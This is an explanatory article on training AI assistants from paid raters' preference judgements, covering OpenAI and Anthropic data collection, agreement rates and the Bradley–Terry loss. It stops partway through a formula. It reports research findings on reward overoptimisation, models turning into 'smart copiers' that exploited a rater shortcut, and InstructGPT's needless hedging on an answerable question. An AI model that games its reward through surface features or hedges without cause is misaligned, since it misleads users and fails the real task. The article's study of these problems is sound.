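# Training a model of helpfulness from paid raters' preference judgements, and what goes wrong with the data

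## What preference judgements are and how they train a model

Companies that build AI assistants pay raters to read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The companies collect thousands of these picks, fit a statistical model that predicts which answers people will choose, and use its predictions to train the assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the company still engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

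In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers gather such choices, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives an invented example. A user asks for the capital of France. One answer is "Paris." The other is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The rater picks the longer one. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt (the text the user typed), two answers, and a record of which answer the rater chose. Both answers name the right city, and the record doesn't include the reason for the choice. A tourist might well agree with the rater, but someone filling in a crossword would need only the one word, and anyone who wanted to rely on the date would have to look it up.

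### Why people compare answers

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program makes an attempt, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to get a higher reward next time. Someone has to supply the rule for calculating the reward. A game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a rule for scoring how helpful an answer is, because that depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they plan to do next.

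A system trained on an approximate rule tends to satisfy the rule without doing the task properly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. An engineer could write a simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings, but the robot would often satisfy the formula without properly scrambling the egg. Text has the same problem. For years researchers graded machine-written summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) compared ROUGE with raters' choices. It matched the raters' choice about 57% of the time for summaries from an ordinary model, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from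 their best models.

When a request has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass a set of tests, developers can reward correctness directly. According to Lambert, preferences are for the other requests, such as judging which of two poems about a goldfish is better or which explanation is clearer.

Asking raters to compare answers has advantages over asking them to mark each one out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same trouble when they asked for fine-grained marks on text. Different raters use the same scale differently, and one rater's standard may shift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues also tested both forms of feedback in training, with a program supplying perfectly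 accurate feedback in place of people. Comparisons taught simulated robots much better than exact scores did, while on Atari video games neither form was consistently better.

A comparison doesn't record how good the answers are, so one of two bad answers still wins. On many rating screens, raters also mark how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points. But Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces this to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting a model, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

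### From comparisons to an assistant

Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text and, usually, on examples of good answers. They generate two answers to each of many prompts and send the pairs to raters, who choose the answer they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The preference model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts it so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. This relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

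The preference model then scores the assistant's attempts in place of the raters, since no company could afford to ask a person about every attempt the assistant makes in training. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons over their whole project, but a single training run used a million scored summaries.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant produces answers, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score as the assistant drifts away from the model it started as, because the preference model was trained on only certain kinds of answer and its scores become unreliable on others. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training several versions of a summariser against one preference model, each more heavily than the last. Raters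 preferred the summaries produced after light training. With more training, they liked the summaries less than the preference model predicted, and with the most training, the model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

A simpler way to use the same scores is to leave the assistant unchanged, generate several answers to a prompt, and keep the one the preference model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with between 8 and 512 candidate summaries. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate preference model. It trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, making each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO makes training considerably simpler, but it uses the same pairs, so the assistant will still pick up habits that raters share.

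### Who does the comparing

Paid raters include crowdworkers and screened contractors. A crowdworker signs up on an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and takes short tasks from whoever posts them, often with little contact with the people who will use the results. A screened contractor has passed a trial and works on one project for weeks or months. Stiennon and colleagues used contractors, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers' choices. This screening probably made the data cleaner, but it also meant that the researchers' preferences influenced which raters' preferences the model would learn.

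Developers hire experts when a layperson couldn't tell which answer is better. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* describes people with software engineering backgrounds who compared code from two models for the data company Snorkel. They followed Snorkel's project guidelines and did not know which versions of the models they were judging. One of them thought the aim was to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write simpler code that is easier to maintain.

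Ordinary users also supply judgements when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. A user asked the question, knows what the answer is for, and may already have tried it out, whereas a paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's question, under written instructions, and then moves on to the next pair. But nobody trains users or checks their clicks, only those who feel like clicking do so, and a thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another. Lambert's list of open questions includes whether the choices raters make at work carry over to what users want, and whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

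### History

The method is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to place handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale of excellence by having people compare them in pairs. The same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and Thurstone used this variation to measure how far apart two specimens lie on the scale. The more lopsided the split of judgements, the greater the distance. The formula most AI developers now use came from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Bradley acknowledged in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed it first, in 1929, for chess players. Bradley's interest came from taste tests. In one example from the 1952 work, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times.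 The first judge chose the pork from diet 1 in one comparison out of ten, the second in seven out of ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, which makes it look as if neither judge had a strong preference.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied learning from human comparisons to modern neural networks. A person watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that looked closer to the goal. From 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour nobody had a formula for. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred their smaller model's summary to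 the one the poster had written. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Greater length accounts for part of that margin, but the result was strong evidence that human choices could teach a language model something that imitation had not.

### Being preferred and being useful

One of the two main numbers developers use to judge the quality of preference data is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters make the same choice. Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters agreed 72% of the time, while choosing between two summaries at random would give 50%. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed among themselves 73% of the time.

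One of their harder pairs shows how raters can disagree. In a long post about shopping for wedding dresses, a bride-to-be wrote that her mother had left when she was 14, that she feared bursting into tears in front of her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party was hard to organise. One summary mentioned the dresses and the bridal party but left out her mother and the feared tears, and wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other contained no errors but mentioned only the tears and the mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. Of the 21 possible pairs of raters, 9 made the same choice, so the agreement rate on this post is 43%. As far as one can tell, the raters split because they weighed accuracy and coverage differently, not because any of them was careless.

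The corresponding measure for the preference model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs (those not used to fit it) in which it scores the chosen answer higher. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger preference model, trained on Reddit posts, on news articles, it matched the raters' choice 66.5% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time on the same material, so the model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did.

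The agreement rate and the preference model's accuracy both compare one judgement with another, and neither measures whether the answer is useful. If every rater took a date as a sign of knowledge and always picked the answer that had one, without checking it, the agreement rate would be 100%. A preference model could also reach 100% accuracy by detecting dates, even if all the dates were wrong.

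Ziegler and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their instructions told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Some raters seem to have used copying as a quick check for accuracy, since a sentence copied whole from the article is unlikely to misstate it. The trained models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which skipped the opening chatter and reproduced whole sentences, and raters preferred their summaries to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a model on the same pool of raters who trained it is "perilous", because a good result shows that the model fits those raters but not whether the raters were tracking anything that matters. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues described those summaries as good according to the raters but fairly poor according to the researchers.

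The researchers' opinion is also a judgement. To learn whether an answer was useful, somebody would have to check later whether the code still worked after a month, or whether the reader of the summary understood the post. That is slow and expensive, and for many requests it is unclear what to measure. Lambert calls the accuracy of a preference model "a proxy for a proxy", because predicting raters' choices well does not guarantee a good assistant, and the choices are themselves a stand-in for what people need.

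Raters' preferences carry some information about quality. Stiennon and colleagues took correct summaries of Reddit posts and swapped the roles of the people in them. Their larger preference model, which had learned to judge summaries only from raters' choices, scored the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time. But a Reddit post is short enough for a rater who suspects a mistake to reread it in a minute. Stiennon and colleagues expected the harder cases to be tasks where people cannot easily evaluate a model's output, and in those a rater has little to judge by except how the answer reads.

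## How OpenAI and Anthropic collected comparisons from paid raters

In March and April 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of how they paid people to compare an assistant's answers. OpenAI tested its raters before hiring them and gave them long written instructions. Anthropic vetted its raters lightly and mostly let them decide what counted as helpful.

### OpenAI's collection for InstructGPT

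*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to carry out written requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and kept the team small to stay in close contact with them.

Candidates took a screening test with four parts. They flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and they ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them in these two parts, so, as in OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, a candidate's chance of being hired depended partly on sharing the researchers' judgements. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate requests, which the researchers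 marked from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could comfortably recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question to build a team that covered a wide range of topics and groups. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings and a writing mark of 6, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final selection by judgement.

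OpenAI trained the preference model on 33,207 prompts. Customers had typed 26,584 of them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Raters wrote the other 6,623, mainly because the project needed instructions to start from and few users of the original GPT-3 typed any.

A rater read the prompt, which might be a request to summarise a news article. Taking the answers one at a time, the rater gave each an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked all the answers, between four and nine of them, from best to worst. The team encouraged ties where two seemed equally good. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the prompts must have produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers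 dropped before training.

While raters were producing the preference model's training data, the team told them to put helpfulness first, because the alternative meant deciding when a model should refuse a request. For the final evaluations, the team ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, so it judged the finished assistant by different priorities from those the preference model had learned. The later instructions explained helpfulness largely by example. A helpful answer deals with the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer corrects the premise. For borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

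The researchers trained new raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and measured how often they agreed. Raters who worked on the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening evidently wasn't needed to get consistent rankings. It was also meant to find people alert to sensitive content, which agreement rates don't measure. To save money, the team had only one person judge most of the comparisons, so disagreement can't be detected in most of the data.

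OpenAI's published figures on the raters' backgrounds come from a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Over 96% of the prompts were in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' beliefs and cultural backgrounds may have affected their judgements, and that the group doesn't represent everyone who would use the models.

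### Anthropic's helpfulness data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, began with crowdworkers in the United States who held a "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read the workers' conversations with the model and kept on those who wrote varied and sophisticated dialogues. They never filtered workers by whether their choices agreed with other people's. They conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also have better judgement about answers, and reading conversations was easier than checking choices. That is plausible, but a worker who asks interesting questions can still choose an answer that contains a made-up fact.

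The team also hired through Upwork, and ended up with about 30 regular raters, half from each platform. It paid the Upwork raters by the hour and the Mechanical Turk raters by the task. The Mechanical Turk raters, who took on more work and had a reason to hurry, supplied 80–85% of the regular raters' comparisons in a typical week. The researchers talked to the regular raters daily on Slack, including about difficult cases.

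Anthropic's raters wrote their own messages to the model, asking for advice or for help with any task they could do in text. They saw two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that answer, with another message and another choice. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one.

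Bai and colleagues deliberately left "helpful" largely undefined. They hoped that a large and varied set of intuitive choices would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked set. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, even though links are easy to check.

The helpfulness data came in three rounds, each with better models behind the screen:

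- In the first, raters made 44,000 comparisons of answers from a language model that behaved roughly as if it had just read some sample conversations with a good assistant.
- In the second, the system wrote several candidate answers, usually 16, and a preference model trained on the first round selected which to show. Raters made 52,000 comparisons.
- In the third, raters compared answers from assistants that had already gone through RLHF. The team updated these about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons.

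Bai and colleagues collected the later rounds because a preference model trained on mediocre answers has seen few excellent ones. They found that their model became less accurate when both answers in a pair scored highly, and such pairs become more common as the assistant improves. The later rounds supplied more of them. The pool of raters also changed over the project, and the researchers thought it had probably improved, so differences between the rounds aren't due only to the models.

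After the fact, the researchers judged about 320 of the pairs themselves. They agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

### Why 73% and 63% are not comparable

OpenAI's figure measures agreement among raters who had the same instructions and chat room and had each passed a test that rewarded agreement. Anthropic's figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers who had not been selected for agreeing with anyone. If OpenAI had left its raters as free to define helpfulness as Anthropic's crowdworkers were, they might well have agreed less often.

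The pairs were different too. A rater who ranks nine answers will often find the best and the worst easy to tell apart. In Anthropic's second round, raters mostly compared two answers that a preference model had already picked out as good. The agreement rate also depends on whether a case where one rater calls a tie and another picks an answer counts as a disagreement, counts as half an agreement or isn't counted. With only 320 pairs, chance alone could move the figure by about five points in either direction. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, since their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

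Some of the gap may still be real. Bai and colleagues call their agreement poor beside OpenAI's. Their preference model still learned a good deal from these choices. On a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the intended answer 86% of the time, while people in another team's test averaged 75%. Finding out which pool of raters gave better judgements would require showing both pools the same pairs and judging their choices by a standard other than agreement.

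### What the designers had to decide

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used some alternative methods in a third collection, *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They had Scale AI send each pair of answers to three to five raters. Each rater first scored both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities, then chose the better one and wrote down why.

When a rater ranks several answers to a prompt, one reading produces many pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. If the rater misreads one answer out of nine, the mistake can affect eight of the 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate judgements, the preference model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning the peculiarities of its training examples. They therefore kept the pairs from each prompt together in training.

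**Ties and strength of preference.** OpenAI allowed ties but discarded them. Anthropic let raters say how strongly they preferred an answer, but discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Wang and colleagues allowed no ties, to stop raters from staying neutral. Their raters had to call one answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid. When the team averaged the raters' choices, 22% of the pairs still tied, and the team dropped those too. All three datasets therefore lost many of their closest comparisons, which leaves few examples of about equally good answers for training a preference model.

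The strength of a preference seems worth keeping. Wang and colleagues trained one preference model that ignored it and another that gave strong preferences more weight. The first scored 91.5 and the second 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether a preference model picks the better of two answers.

Wang and colleagues instructed raters to follow a strict order of priorities: following the request, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. If all else was equal, raters were to choose the shorter answer. Such rules can affect how the trained assistant responds. Somebody asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would very likely explode, but InstructGPT's answer was that the result couldn't be predicted accurately because so many factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this excessive hedging came partly from their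 own instructions, which told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

In the data from Wang and colleagues, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Raters may have favoured the second answer because they read it last, but stronger models may also have written it more often, and it led by a similar margin in the separate helpfulness marks. Showing the answers in random order would stop order bias from favouring any one model, though the bias would still affect individual choices.

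Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they meant. But they were writing them as part of a job, and might have asked different things at home. OpenAI's customers wrote prompts for real purposes, which the raters had to guess. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and acknowledged that a rater's reading could differ from what the user intended. The customers were also not a cross-section of the public, since OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

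### Marking answers and comparing them

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the most direct evidence that the format of the question affects which answer raters prefer. Thirteen crowdworkers marked 500 pairs of answers from a small language model, scoring each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined several people's judgements on each pair, and the two formats gave the same verdict on only about 41% of pairs.

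The mismatch is less serious than it sounds, because most of it involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In about 14%, the answer with the higher mark lost the comparison. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer about two thirds of the time. Different people did the marking and the comparing, so part of the mismatch must be ordinary disagreement between people.

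Bansal and colleagues also ran the test with GPT-3.5, a language model, as the judge in both formats, and its verdicts differed on 58% of pairs. Most of the mismatches again involved ties. Because the judge was the same this time, the format must account for much of the difference. The crowdworkers' explanations suggest how. In one case, workers comparing the answers chose a dense one because the other seemed dull, while workers marking the answers separately gave the dense one a low mark for not doing what the instruction asked. For the workers who saw both side by side, the contrast between the answers apparently mattered more than the request.

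The effect carried over into testing. Bansal and colleagues trained one preference model on GPT-3.5's marks and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the picks against answers from an OpenAI model. When they compared answers in pairs, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on marks by 5.3. When they gave marks instead, the model trained on comparisons improved it by about 4 points and the one trained on marks by about 5. That difference is too small to show that training on marks is better. But a developer who both trains and tests with comparisons could see an advantage that nearly disappears when people give marks instead.

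Wang and colleagues came to the milder conclusion that the format matters little so long as training uses the strength of the preference. The difference between two answers' helpfulness marks closely tracked how strongly raters preferred one over the other, with a correlation of 0.90. A preference model trained on the marks scored 93.0 on RewardBench, about the same as the 92.7 for the best one trained only on comparisons. But their raters gave the marks and made the choice in one sitting, with both answers in front of them, and would naturally have tried to be consistent. Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness mark, raters leaned towards one in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons pick up differences too small for a five-point scale, and training on the marks first and the comparisons second gave a better preference model (93.7) than either alone.

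### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, describes how OpenAI collects judgements now. The company is hiring hundreds of contractors to judge possible replies to real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT. The instructions ask for helpful, accurate answers in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors are also meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as a person.

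Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist in California who does similar work for Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI. She reviews anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT and rates the answers against a rubric, usually in half-hour blocks. Most of the projects pay $17 to $20 an hour.

Like InstructGPT, Project Lily has paid strangers judge answers to real users' requests, but the written summary is a useful addition. In 2022, if a rater misunderstood a request, the only sign might be an odd ranking. A reviewer can now compare the summary with the prompt to see whether the contractor understood the request, and can read the contractor's reasons in the critiques.

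Some tasks also come with a summary of what the user has previously asked ChatGPT for, sometimes including where the user lives. This context could help a contractor judge what would be useful, but the contractor also learns more about a stranger who probably doesn't expect anyone to read their conversations. Cox saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself. OpenAI withholds usernames and uses a model to remove personal details from the conversations, though it acknowledges that the model sometimes removes too little and sometimes too much. The contractor may therefore learn private things about the user or lose the detail that explains the request.

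## How InstructGPT's preference model was fitted

Like most preference models, InstructGPT's was a language model with a new last layer. The usual last layer converts the model's internal summary of the text so far into one number for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and those numbers determine how likely each token is to come next. Ouyang and colleagues replaced this layer with one that outputs a single number, the score of an answer to a prompt.

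The preference model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest InstructGPT assistant had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter preference model could have fitted the raters' choices somewhat better, but its training was unstable and running it would have taken far more computing power. The smaller model therefore scored answers from assistants of every size.

### From a choice to a loss

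Raters supply choices and the model produces scores, so fitting it requires a formula that connects the two. In the Bradley–Terry model every answer has a strength, a positive number, and the chance that a rater chooses A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 75% of the time. A neural network's output can be negative, so developers write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then gives

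P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Elo chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

To fit the model, developers look for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of thousands of numbers below 1. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign makes lower values better. Each preference pair then contributes

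loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

When the two scores are equal, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's. If the rejected answer scores much higher, the loss is roughly the difference between the two scores.

If a half-trained model gives the longer of Lambert's two answers about the capital of France a score of 1.2 and "Paris." a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater chooses the longer answer is σ(0.8), or 0.69. If the rater does choose it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37.

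Training then follows the gradient, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss fastest. For this loss, the gradient pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down by the same amount, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The push is therefore large when that probability was low, and shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches 1. The table shows one update that moves each score by a tenth of the push.

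| | Rater chooses the longer answer | Rater chooses "Paris." |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the update | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Push on each score | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| New score of the longer answer | 1.231 | 1.131 |
| New score of "Paris." | 0.369 | 0.469 |
| New predicted chance of choosing the longer answer | 0.70 | 0.66 |

A real update changes the model's parameters, which changes the scores of other answers as well as those being compared. If the changed parameters respond to dates, for example, answers containing dates will score a little higher on prompts about bridges and composers too. This allows a model fitted to about 33,000 rankings to score answers that nobody has judged, but it can also spread a habit of the raters to subjects on which they never expressed a preference.

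Training settles where the pushes that widen the difference in scores balance those that narrow it. If raters choose the longer answer 69% of the time, this happens at a difference of 0.8, where 69% of the updates widen the difference with a push of 0.31 and 31% narrow it with a push of 0.69. The difference at this point equals the logarithm of the odds, here log(0.69/0.31). OpenAI usually had only one person's judgement of each pair, so the pushes have to balance across many similar pairs.

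Reading probabilities from a preference model's scores seems to work reasonably well. Bai and colleagues checked whether the probabilities implied by their models' scores matched how often raters made the predicted choice. The match was very close for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. They add that these probabilities can be trusted only for answers like those in the training data.

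### Turning rankings into pairs

InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each answer is paired with K−1 others and this counts every pair twice. If a rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, the pairs are AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, and the first letter in each pair is the chosen answer. If the rater ties B with C, that pair is dropped and five remain.

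Shuffling all these pairs into one dataset made the model overfit, because a single pass could train it on the same answer many times. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs and so contributes to up to eight separate updates. When Ouyang and colleagues made more than one pass, the model's predictions on unseen pairs got clearly worse.

They solved this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. Each answer now influenced only one update, and the model had to process it only once because the same score was used in all eight of its pairs. They also divided each ranking's total loss by its number of pairs. Otherwise a prompt with nine answers would have counted six times as much as a prompt with four. The model stopped overfitting, and its accuracy on unseen pairs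 rose considerably.

OpenAI dropped tied pairs, but the loss can include them. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), OpenAI's earlier WebGPT project, which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, counted a tie as half a preference for each answer. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss for a tie would be the average of 0.37 and 1.17, or 0.77. With equal scores it would be 0.69, the minimum, so training on ties moves the two scores closer together.

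The Plackett–Luce model can instead fit a whole ranking at once. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, where the rater picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. With two answers, it is the same as Bradley–Terry. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), mentions the early Starling models as examples of this approach but describes using pairs as standard.

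### Why only differences have meaning

Adding 100 to every score would not change the differences between scores, the predicted probabilities or the loss, so the data can't determine where zero is. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that their raters' demonstration answers averaged 0.

The shift can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, because raters only compared answers to the same prompt. If a poem scores 1.2 and tax advice scores 0.4, the comparisons give no direct reason to call the poem better.

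The difference between two answers' scores corresponds to the probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one. With a lead of 0.8, raters should choose that answer 69% of the time, and with a lead of 2.2, 90% of the time. Beyond that, even a large increase in the lead changes the prediction little, and going from 3 to 4 moves it only from 95% to 98%. Bai and colleagues concluded that developers should expect diminishing returns from further training once an assistant's scores are high.

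### How accurate the model was, and how accurate it could have been

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the preference model had learned more than the tastes of particular raters. They divided their raters into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. The models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of raters in the training groups and 69.6% accurate for unseen raters, so most of what a model learned carried over to other people. But the unseen raters came from the same screened team and worked under the same instructions, so this is weak evidence about users in general.

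An accuracy of 72% sounds poor for a model whose scores are supposed to represent quality. But if raters disagree with each other, no model can match all of their choices. Suppose every pair has a majority answer, the one that most raters would choose, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree if both pick it or if both pick the other one, so

agreement rate = p² + (1−p)²

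A perfect preference model would always pick the answer that most raters prefer. If each rater picks that answer with probability p, the model would match a single rater's label with probability p, and two raters choosing independently would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which gives p ≈ 0.755, so even a perfect model would match a single label only about 75% of the time. It would match the majority vote of three such raters about 85% of the time.

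This calculation assumes that the researchers were as likely to pick the majority answer as the crowdworkers were. If the researchers picked it 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would have picked it only about 66% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every pair, which is certainly false, because some pairs contain an obvious winner and others are nearly a toss-up. If raters were unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 63% of the time, but a perfect model would be right on only 63% of labels (all of the 26%, and half of the remaining 74%). The ceiling is 75.5% if p is the same for every pair, and any other mixture that produces 63% agreement gives a ceiling between these two.

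InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so by the same reasoning, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting their choices is between 72.6% and 83.6%. The preference model's accuracy of 72.4% may therefore have been close to that maximum or about 11 points below it, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, gives an idea of how much p varies. Meta's raters chose between two answers and marked how much better the winner was. Meta's helpfulness preference model was 80.7% accurate on pairs where the rater marked the winner "significantly better", 67.5% on "better", 60.9% on "slightly better" and 54.7% on "negligibly better" or unsure. Some of that drop must come from the model's failure to detect small differences, but Meta reports that raters also agreed with each other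 less on the closer pairs.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, p varies between pairs, because the chance of picking the better answer depends on how much higher it scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the formula to simulate raters on 300,000 pairs whose true scores they knew. The simulated rater chose the lower-scoring answer in 33.6% of the pairs, so even someone who knew every true score would have matched only 66.4% of the labels.

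### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score for all raters and treats any disagreement between them as chance variation around that score. Lambert points out that this one number has to cover honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and any influence from the wording of the task. If groups of raters have opposed preferences, the formula averages them. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal that such groups exist, and separating them requires rankings of at least three answers. OpenAI had collected such rankings, but its loss function used them only as pairs.

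A single score also can't represent circular preferences. A rater might choose A over B because A is more accurate, B over C because B is clearer, and C over A because C is shorter. If 60% of raters make each of these choices, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts an even split for every pair instead of 60–40.

Multiplying the probabilities of the raters' judgements is correct only if one mistake doesn't make another more likely. This assumption of independence fails within a ranking, where one misread answer affects several pairs, and across raters who share a weakness. If some raters overlook a false date and others wrongly doubt a true one, the errors tend to cancel in a large dataset. But if most raters are impressed by dates, the model will learn to reward them, and more data will only reinforce this. Random choices do less harm to the ordering of answers, though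 they pull every predicted probability towards one half.

In the formula, a rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. It doesn't account for which answer came first on the screen, how tired the rater was, or how seeing one answer changed the rater's view of the other. Bansal and colleagues' crowdworkers seemed to judge a dense answer more favourably when it appeared beside a dull one, which a fixed score for each answer can't reproduce.

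The textbook describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well. That seems fair for predicting which of two ordinary answers most raters would choose. The formula's assumptions matter more when a developer treats the scores as measurements of quality and trains an assistant to raise them.

### Recording how strong a preference is

The basic loss treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Meta's team tried to use the strength their raters had marked by subtracting a margin, m, inside the formula:

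loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

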